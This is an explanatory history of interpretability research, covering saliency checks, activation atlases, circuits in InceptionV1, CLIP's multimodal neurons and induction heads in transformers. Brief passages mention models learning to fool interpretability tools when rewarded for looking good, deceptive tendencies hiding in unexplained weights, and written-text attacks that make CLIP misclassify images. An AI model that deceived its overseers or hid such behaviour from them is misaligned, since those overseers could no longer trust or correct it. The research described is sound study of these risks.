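Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no network. Maps from gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, because the input supplies the outline. But the signs of the values in these maps almost immediately lost any relation to those in the original.

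This suggests that readers should rely more on whether a contribution is positive or negative than on the shape of a map. Grad-CAM, the method most similar to the 2018 formula in these tests, passed them. It multiplies activations in a late hidden layer by gradients averaged over the image.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues later proved, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), that a large class of methods, including integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They did not show that the methods usually fail this way. They also point out that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better when the question is well defined.

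### From thousands of activations to a few groups

Even if the contributions were correct, there would be too many to read. Olah and his co-authors estimated that checking all the channels with a slight effect on the output would take hours. Adding up the contributions across positions or channels shortens the list but loses information. A reader learns that a floppy-ear detector mattered, or that the upper left of the image mattered, but not that the detector mattered in that part of the image.

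They turned to non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which looks for channels and positions that are active together. It arranges the layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ P × C, with no negative entries in P or C

Each row of C describes a group by how much of each channel it contains. The matching column of P is a heat map of where the group is active. Suppose an ear channel and a fur channel have activations of 4 and 2 at one position, and 8 and 4 at another. A single group with the mixture (2, 1) and strengths of 2 and 4 reproduces all four numbers. For mixed4a, six groups would need 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352, and a reader would have only six pictures and six heat maps to look at.

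Because no values are negative, the groups can't cancel each other out. This makes the approximation less efficient, but in the researchers' experience it produced more independent and meaningful groups. The attribution formula still works, with a group's contribution equal to the sum of its parts' contributions.

Factorizing the table of activations summarizes what the network detected, while factorizing the table of attributions summarizes what caused its answer. Either way, the groups describe only one photograph, and the article warns against reusing them on another. Six groups can therefore summarize a decision about one Labrador without showing how the network recognizes Labradors in general.

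Olah and his co-authors hoped that people could eventually use such summaries to give feedback during training, so that a model would learn to make the right decisions for the right reasons. They also recognized that this would reward a model for looking good in the interface, so it might learn to fool the people using it. Geirhos and colleagues later built manipulated networks that show this is possible in principle.

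### A map of a million activations

The next article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, addressed the restriction to one image. It appeared in March 2019, after Olah and Schubert had moved to OpenAI. They wrote it with Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson at Google.

The researchers ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. An algorithm called UMAP laid out the million vectors on a flat surface, keeping similar ones close together. They drew a grid over this layout, averaged the vectors in each cell, and optimized an image to match each average. For each cell, they also averaged the vectors' contributions to every label, so that the cell could show the label it most supports.

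To match a mixture of channels, they changed the objective of feature visualization. If v is the average vector and h is the vector that the image produces, they maximized

(h·v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

where the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. With n = 2, an image with h·v = 10 and a cosine of 1 scores 10. An image with h·v = 15 and a cosine of 0.6 scores only 5.4, because it excites some of the channels strongly but gets the mixture wrong.

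In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads occupy one region, and sand merges gradually into water in another. To see how the network recognizes a fireboat, the researchers highlighted the cells in mixed4d that contribute to that label. These cells showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network apparently uses the water to tell the two apart.

### The baseball and the shark

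The most convincing evidence in either article comes from a prediction about the network's behaviour. Carter and his co-authors made an atlas of the activations that help distinguish a grey whale from a great white shark. One cell on the shark's side looked like a baseball and contributed most strongly to the classes for various kinds of ball. They suspected that the same detector responds to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark.

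They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

Other comparisons led to similar predictions. Something like a steam locomotive counted as evidence for "scuba diver" over "snorkel", perhaps because it resembles an air tank, and noodles counted as evidence for "wok" over "frying pan". The researchers tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs. The patches changed the label to the intended one on about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size. OpenAI's announcement gives a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for other patches.

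The researchers compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it did not work merely by covering up part of the whale. A stricter control would use other everyday objects that the atlas gives no reason to choose. The researchers also acknowledge that many comparisons yield no such patch, that they tested only one model, and that patches optimized by computer to fool a network are far more reliable. Still, people found these weaknesses by looking inside the network, and it then behaved roughly as they expected. Most of the attributions in the 2018 article were never tested this way.

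OpenAI presented atlases as a way to audit networks before people rely on them. A serious limitation for this purpose is that atlases show only activations from the sampled photographs, so a failure on unusual inputs will not appear if the sample contains none. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers or models.

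The researchers were also unhappy that an atlas hides how activations combine. A network can mix hundreds of neurons in a huge number of ways, but an atlas shows only averages of common mixtures. They vaguely suspected that matrix factorization might help, but did not know how.

### What came back later

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues built directly on this method in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), a project Olah guided, and cited the 2018 article for its combination of attribution and NMF. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They changed the method by using integrated gradients and applying NMF mainly to attributions instead of activations. They also computed the groups from a few thousand game frames at once, so the same groups applied to every frame.

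Because the groups were now fixed, the researchers could edit the network to ignore one of them. After they removed the buzzsaw group, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies stayed about the same. This is a stronger test than the baseball because it changes the proposed cause inside the network. But when Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the explanation left out.

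The connection to sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic later used to find features in language models, is less direct. Like NMF, they rewrite activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of more meaningful units. But they learn one dictionary for all inputs, usually with more units than the layer has neurons, whereas the 2018 method compressed one image into a handful of groups. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces this family of methods to neuroscientists who developed it to analyse neural recordings. The resemblance to NMF is not evidence that one led to the other.

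The 2018 attribution formula also appears in Anthropic's attribution graphs, where the strength of a connection is the activation of one feature times the derivative of the next feature's input with respect to it. In 2018 this product was only an approximation across several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues make it exact within a substitute model by replacing or freezing the nonlinear steps for each prompt. They credit the core logic to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky and co-workers, and the treatment of attention to Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits. Olah and Carter worked on both the 2018 article and *Circuit Tracing*, so the earlier work probably had some influence, but the paper credits the later work.

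Freezing the nonlinear steps also seems to make activation times gradient more accurate than integrated gradients, a more elaborate method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. The researchers ranked neurons by each method, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. With the frozen version of activation times gradient, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. This version outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

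## Why did the group at OpenAI start reading the weights between neurons?

An activation atlas shows which mixtures of activations occur in a layer, but not how the network computes them from the layer below, which is information contained in the weights. Olah began trying to explain individual neurons by their weights in 2018, and his group at OpenAI, the Clarity team, joined him. Gabriel Goh worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons, and Cammarata went on to larger circuits.

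Researchers had often examined the weights in a network's first layer, which are easy to interpret because they multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. Hardly anyone examined weights deeper in the network. Suppose neuron 102 in one layer has a weight of 0.4 to neuron 379 in the next. The number is useless to someone who doesn't know what the neurons detect. But if the first detects lines and the second detects curves, the weight means that a line in this position counts as evidence for a curve. In his June 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore divided reverse engineering into two steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights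 to its code.

The group therefore used feature visualization in a new way, treating the optimized pictures as variable names for neurons. A picture of a car is more informative and easier to remember than "mixed4c:447". Labelling errors also became more serious, since anyone who mislabels a neuron will misread every weight connected to it.

### Three claims

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues set out the approach in their essay *Zoom In*, which makes three claims:

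1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activation space.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, often with fewer than a dozen features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

The first two claims also hold that people can study features and circuits rigorously and understand them. The essay describes all three claims as speculative and compares them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and his co-authors thought their research would suffer least if their own third claim, universality, turned out to be false. Researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few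 important models and hope that these didn't change every year.

### Seven arguments about curves

The group used curve detectors as its main test case. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that networks contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall somewhere in between. InceptionV1 has ten of them in layer mixed3b. They all respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

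Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* reports many of the measurements.

1. When the researchers optimized images to activate the neurons, they always got curves, even when they added the diversity term.
2. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly off angle.
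3. Simple computer-drawn curves can raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one detector faded as that of the next one rose.
5. The weights leading into the neurons form a recognizable method of detecting curves.
6. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors as one would expect, to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.
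7. The group wrote weights by hand that produce similar neurons.

For the second argument, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Strong activations came from curves, but they were so rare that most of the images he would call curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. An activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images then counts as much as one of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's expected output.

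They explained the rest as labelling errors and noise, partly because their attribution pictures showed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This is fairly weak evidence, because the neurons that excite a curve detector are mostly line and curve detectors, so a picture made from them is likely to contain curves anyway.

The detectors are also fragile, as barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move their activations by several standard deviations. At some orientations, none of the ten neurons responds much. The group partly explained these gaps by pointing to other neurons, called double curve detectors, that respond to curves at two very different angles. Cammarata and his co-authors had expected to understand the family in a week, but they spent months on it.

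### Reading a grid of weights

InceptionV1 builds these detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. The grid below is an invented example for an arch detector.

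| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Upper | −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Middle | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the simpler detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions along the arch and 0 elsewhere, it adds 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 16 to the later detector's sum. If the same five activations lie in a straight line across the middle row, they add only 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. The later detector responds most when every point along a larger curve has a small piece of curve pointing the right way, which Olah and colleagues call a tangent curve. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they inhibit the later detector. The pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next, so someone who understands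 one of the ten circuits largely understands the others.

The group computed these grids from two sets of weights stored in the network. InceptionV1 first combines the channels into a smaller set with a 1×1 convolution, then applies the 5×5 convolution to the result. The group multiplied the weights of the two convolutions together, which ignores a ReLU between them.

To check their understanding, the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their account of the method. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that these artificial neurons' responses to drawn curves approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

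This is probably the best of the seven arguments, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce neurons that behave so similarly. But drawn curves are the easiest test, since the group designed the artificial neurons to detect curves. Similar responses to drawn curves don't show that the two sets of neurons agree on photographs, or that the rest of InceptionV1 would classify equally well with the artificial ones. Olah told 80,000 Hours that it is possible to splice such hand-written weights into the original network in place of the part they imitate.

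### A feature that nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the researchers had not expected. This helps answer a sceptic who might say that the group understood curve detectors only because people already expect a vision system to have them. The family consists of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. A typical example is a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background.

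The group explained these neurons by their weights too. In the layer below, one cluster of neurons responds to fine patterns and another to coarse ones, mostly regardless of direction. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-pattern cluster on the left and negative ones on the right, and the weights from the coarse-pattern cluster are reversed. All fifteen detectors use the same two clusters in different arrangements. The researchers confirmed the clusters by applying non-negative matrix factorization, which they had earlier used to summarize activations, to the weights.

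In the next layer, these neurons mainly help to detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the largest weights from the family, eight help detect boundaries. Many of them respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because an object's edge is in the same place whether the object or its background is in focus.

### Dog heads

Olah and colleagues also traced a four-layer circuit that recognizes dogs' heads. InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirror-image set for heads facing right. Over three layers, the two pathways develop in parallel and inhibit each other. The network then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

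A simplified version shows why the inhibition matters. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = max(0, L − R)

right = max(0, R − L)

head = left + right

If L is 8 and R is 1, the head neuron gets 7. If both are 8, as they might be for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, it gets 0. A network that just added the parts would get 16 for the jumble and 9 for the real head. The weights also specify where the parts should be. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.

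The researchers were surprised that gradient descent had found such an elaborate solution, since a neuron that ignored the arrangement of the parts would have been much simpler. Some connections bypass the left and right pathways, so the network has other ways to recognize a dog's head. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that after the group removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for the direction it seems to detect, but weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit, including whether the two sides inhibit each other as described.

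### Cars stored in dog neurons

The third circuit in *Zoom In* begins with a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. Its weights are easy to read: wheels excite it at the bottom of its receptive field, and car windows excite it at the top. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, even though one would expect a better car detector there.

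Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, because later layers can still distinguish which is present. Anthropic later developed this idea into a mathematical theory. The example rules out the explanation that the polysemantic neurons arose because the network never learned to distinguish cars from dogs, since it had a neuron for cars alone and mixed that signal with others only afterwards.

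Superposition makes weights much harder to read. When a neuron that only detects wheels connects to one that only detects cars, the weight between them has one meaning. If each neuron responds to five unrelated things, the weight combines 25 possible connections, and researchers can't separate them by looking at its value. For example, a positive weight from 4e:55, the neuron for cats and cars, might help a later neuron recognize cats or cars, or might help with one and interfere with the other. The essay suggested that researchers might "unfold" such a network into one with pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons, but it offered no way to do either.

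By June 2020, according to Olah, the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision, the first few layers. These are the researchers' own estimates, and "quite well" is not a defined standard, but the estimates suggest the method worked much better near the input than in later layers. In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters.

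### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The group then turned to CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions from the internet instead of sorting images into fixed categories. CLIP has a text side and an image side, which was a convolutional network called a ResNet in the versions studied. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image side in four versions of CLIP, concentrating on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4.

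Many neurons there respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. The best-known one responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers called such neurons multimodal and compared them with neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

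They studied each neuron using optimized pictures, the photographs that activated it most, and images of English words. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had understandable parts, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. This is better evidence than a gallery of striking examples, although the people who judged the neurons were also the ones proposing the idea.

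For a few neurons, they also labelled images by hand across the whole range of activations. They labelled about 650 for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron also responds more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence, so it represents a topic more than a single face. For an East Africa neuron, the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The far more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity, which a researcher looking only at the top images would have missed.

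The neurons also helped to explain what the model does. The researchers built a simple classifier that used only three neurons per category on average, and its top five guesses included the correct answer for 56.4% of photographs. That is poor by modern standards, but surprisingly good for so few neurons.

The team also found that anyone can fool CLIP with a pen. After they realized that CLIP reads text in images and uses it to classify them, Alec Radford, who developed the model, proposed attacking it with written words. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times gets a score of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The researchers used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy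 bank. The summary also lists offensive associations, including a Middle East neuron linked with terrorism.

A search through neurons still misses some of what the model represents. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often recognize that their own photographs were from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. They couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, or a neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They concluded that the information was probably somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction. Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP were also odd in a new way. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, apparently because they are spelled similarly.

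### What the circuits leave out

Olah and colleagues chose the three circuits in *Zoom In* as illustrations, from a network with thousands of neurons. They also acknowledged that they did not understand the role of the many smaller weights coming into curve detectors. Selecting examples and leaving these weights unexplained could each make the network look more orderly than it is.

Readers concerned about AI safety discussed the second problem online soon after the essay appeared. Even if researchers could explain 95% of a network's weights, the other 5% might contain something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. Defenders of circuits thought anything so complex was unlikely to end up there unless the network had somehow come to conceal it. Others were less sure, because adversarial examples show that networks use patterns people can't see. One suggestion was to rebuild a network from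 only the parts people understand and measure how much worse it performs.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment of roughly this kind on CLIP. The researchers kept only the features in a circuit they had extracted and disrupted all the others. The circuit did about as badly as a random set of features of the same size. They then restored the other features, starting with the most active. The ratio of the recovered logit to the original was 0.50 with 3% of them restored and 0.98 with 4%. The result concerns a different kind of network and a newer method of finding circuits, so it does not refute the 2020 account of curves. But it shows that a small remainder can be essential, as the critics feared.

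Work on polysemantic neurons has progressed further. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) took a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders and removed connections that mattered little for one or the other, leaving a separate subcircuit for each. As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same images into two halves. The resulting subcircuits overlapped, as expected if the original separation reflected the two subjects.

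Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, to the original network. Gorton found features that closely match the known curve neurons and others that fill several of the gaps between them. One of the double curve neurons was mainly a mixture of two ordinary curve features and another double curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature came at least partly from a flaw in the autoencoder. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey.

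These results support the first claim of *Zoom In* as the paper stated it, with features as directions and not necessarily neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions even that version. The orientation of a curve varies continuously from 0° to 360°, so a list of separate directions, one for each narrow range of angles, breaks up a single quantity. The researchers trained a different kind of dictionary, whose entries are small groups of directions, and found that one group covered every orientation.

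Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, place any angle θ on a circle. The group also contained versions of this pair that repeat faster, cos 2θ with sin 2θ and cos 3θ with sin 3θ. The values of cos 2θ and sin 2θ stay the same when a curve is turned by 180°, because doubling the angle makes the half turn a full one. This explains an old observation by Olah's team that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180° instead of 360°. On this view, the ten curve neurons are real and the team described them correctly, but they are samples from a larger object that nobody could see by examining one neuron at a time.

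### Do other networks, and mice, have the same features?

In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in models trained to recognize places instead of objects. They wrote that better evidence would require researchers to characterize a feature carefully, show that the same feature and not merely a correlated one forms in many models, and then show that similar weights produce it.

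*High-Low Frequency Detectors* meets part of this standard. The family appears in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet at nearly the same relative depth as in InceptionV1, 29% to 33% of the way through the network. The group also factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, and again found one component for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, in opposite arrangements. Finding these features in a ResNet also partly answers another objection from the online discussion. A ResNet adds each layer's output to a running total, and one reader thought that ResNets must therefore work by gradual adjustments too diffuse for people to follow.

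But all these models are convolutional and learned from broadly similar photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a curve circuit in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Line detectors also combine into a curve detector there, and lines and curves combine into a more complex detector. This is a significant extension because a transformer's design doesn't force it to apply small filters across an image.

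The evidence is much weaker for later layers and other tasks. In the 2021 interview, Olah said that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", but his group had compared only a few families of early features. In his 2020 talk, he had mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely to lack meaningful features. CLIP's early layers resemble those of other vision models, but its last layers are very different and also vary between versions of CLIP. Goh and colleagues found an Australia neuron in every version they examined but a UK neuron in only some. Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in all of them.

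*Zoom In* proposed an especially demanding test of universality, in which biologists would look in a brain for a feature first discovered in an artificial network. Finding it there would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate feature.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues found something similar in mice. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response and used them to create 20 images per neuron. The images were made to differ as much as possible while each was still predicted to produce at least 85% of the strongest response. This is essentially feature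 visualization with a diversity term, applied to a model of a brain cell. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the new images produced on average 75% of the response to the single best image, so the models' predictions held up fairly well.

For many neurons, the 20 images had two parts. The neuron responded to different pieces of the same texture in one part, usually with fine detail, but only to a fixed pattern in the other, usually a coarse one. Photographs that strongly activated these neurons tended to show the boundary of an object, where the level of detail changed. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are also used mainly to detect object boundaries.

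The match is not exact, because the artificial neurons respond to coarse patterns in general, while the mouse neurons need a particular one. The discovery was also not completely independent of the earlier work, since Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's co-authors, had discussed links with neuroscience with Olah's group before *Zoom In* appeared. But the procedure that produced the images did not assume that the neurons would have two parts or prefer different levels of detail on each side, so the researchers probably did not build in the resemblance.

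## What had to be rebuilt when Anthropic turned to language models?

Feature visualization, which Olah's group had used to name the neurons in InceptionV1, hardly works on text. Gradient ascent builds a picture through thousands of small changes, such as making a pixel one percent brighter, but no token lies one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A program can instead optimize the embedding, which is a list of numbers, but the result usually falls between the embeddings of real tokens and so corresponds to no readable text.

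At Anthropic the group therefore relied more on real examples. Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website where colleagues could look up examples from the dataset, edit the text and see how the activations changed, which helps show what causes them. Losing the optimized pictures probably mattered less than one might expect, since photographs had helped people more than those pictures did in the later experiments with InceptionV1.

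Attention was a harder problem because the text itself determines which earlier tokens supply information, whereas in InceptionV1 a small grid of weights shows the whole connection between two detectors. The group responded by reading the weights of the smallest models it could make. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues published an analysis of transformers with zero, one and two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called removing the MLPs a very dramatic simplification, and said they did it partly because they had had much less success understanding those layers.

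### Where a head attends and what it copies

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate a direct connection between two distant layers. They multiply the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights to get what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the earlier layer's output feeds into the later layer.

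Many neurons also have to write their output to the same residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so the first 25 MLP layers of a 50-layer model have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some neurons seem to free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, but in practice they do. A March 2023 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* confirmed this and tentatively attributed it to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

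For each token, an attention head multiplies the stream vector x by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores for all present and earlier tokens into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then adds up the values using these weights, multiplies by a fourth set of weights, W_O, and writes the result to token i's stream. Written out in full, apart from a constant scaling, this is

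Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head's four weight matrices appear only in two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call it the query-key (QK) circuit when they trace it back to the tokens. W_OV = W_O W_V, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head copies from wherever it attends. Queries and keys mean little on their own, since many different pairs of W_Q and W_K give the same product.

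The separation also lets a researcher run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. If the model has no MLPs and one ignores a normalization step, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so the researcher can calculate exactly how much each token and head contributed to them.

### Models with zero layers and one layer

With no layers, the model multiplies the token t by its embedding weights W_E and then by the unembedding weights W_U, which produce the logits:

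logits = W_U W_E t

A transformer with no layers can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". It does this through the product of its embedding and unembedding matrices, which also appears in every larger transformer as the path that bypasses all the layers. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds that small parts of trained language models, with less than 0.2% of the parameters, are enough to make bigram predictions. These parts are concentrated in the first MLP layer, so larger models don't rely mainly on the direct path for bigrams.

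Adding one attention layer adds one term per head:

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

The expression in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It shows how attending to one token changes the logit of every possible next token. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. Together the tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind".

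Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copy. When such a head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit, provided the token could plausibly follow the present one. The researchers computed the eigenvalues of each head's OV table to detect copying without reading the whole table. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. The measure isn't perfect, because a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

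The tables also explain some mistakes. "Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are both common phrases. One table connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and the other connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither holds all three words of a phrase. A head that learns both phrases therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". These errors would be hard to explain from the model's output alone.

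It is less clear that anyone fully understands such a model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A head copies information from a 768-dimensional stream using only 64 dimensions, so each table is heavily compressed, and it isn't obvious how best to summarize it. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database.

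Skip-trigrams are also an incomplete description, because attention weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. Suppose a model sees only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After Q, no single earlier letter helps predict the last one, because A, B, C and D each appear once before T and once before F. Adding up separate contributions from the letters can't predict it either.

But one head can attend to B whenever B is present, and then do nothing. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D, raising T if it attends to C and F if it attends to D. A second head does the opposite for strings that begin with B. The heads solve the task by comparing all the earlier tokens, and a list of triplets doesn't show this comparison. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote but don't pursue it.

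### How two heads complete a pattern

A second attention layer lets its heads use the output of first-layer heads. That output can affect the later heads' queries, keys or values, and in the two-layer model the group studied, the important effect was on the keys. Olah found that some second-layer heads used this effect to continue sequences that had appeared before, and he and his colleagues called them induction heads.

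In the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens, a sensible guess for the next token is B, because B followed A last time. The model makes this prediction in three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, and writes that token's identity into a separate part of the stream. The stream at B now contains both "this is B" and "the previous token was A".
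2. In the second layer, the induction head makes its query at the final A from "this is A". It makes its keys from the part of the stream that holds the previous token. The key at B therefore matches the query, although B itself is nothing like A.
3. The head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of B.

The table works through the second step with invented scores of 6 for a match and 0 for anything else.

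| Position | Token | Previous token, from the first head | Score for the query "A" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 99.3% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.2% |

Without the first head, the key at position 2 would contain only B and no information about the A before it, which is why ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads. If there is no earlier A, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

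The same mechanism works for tokens the model has never seen together, because it compares tokens with each other instead of using a stored table of pairs. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, which look nothing like the training text, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. The account requires the second head's QK circuit to match a token with a copy of itself and its OV circuit to copy, so both circuits should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads they did. This is good evidence because the researchers had picked out these heads for the strength of their connection to the first layer, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues.

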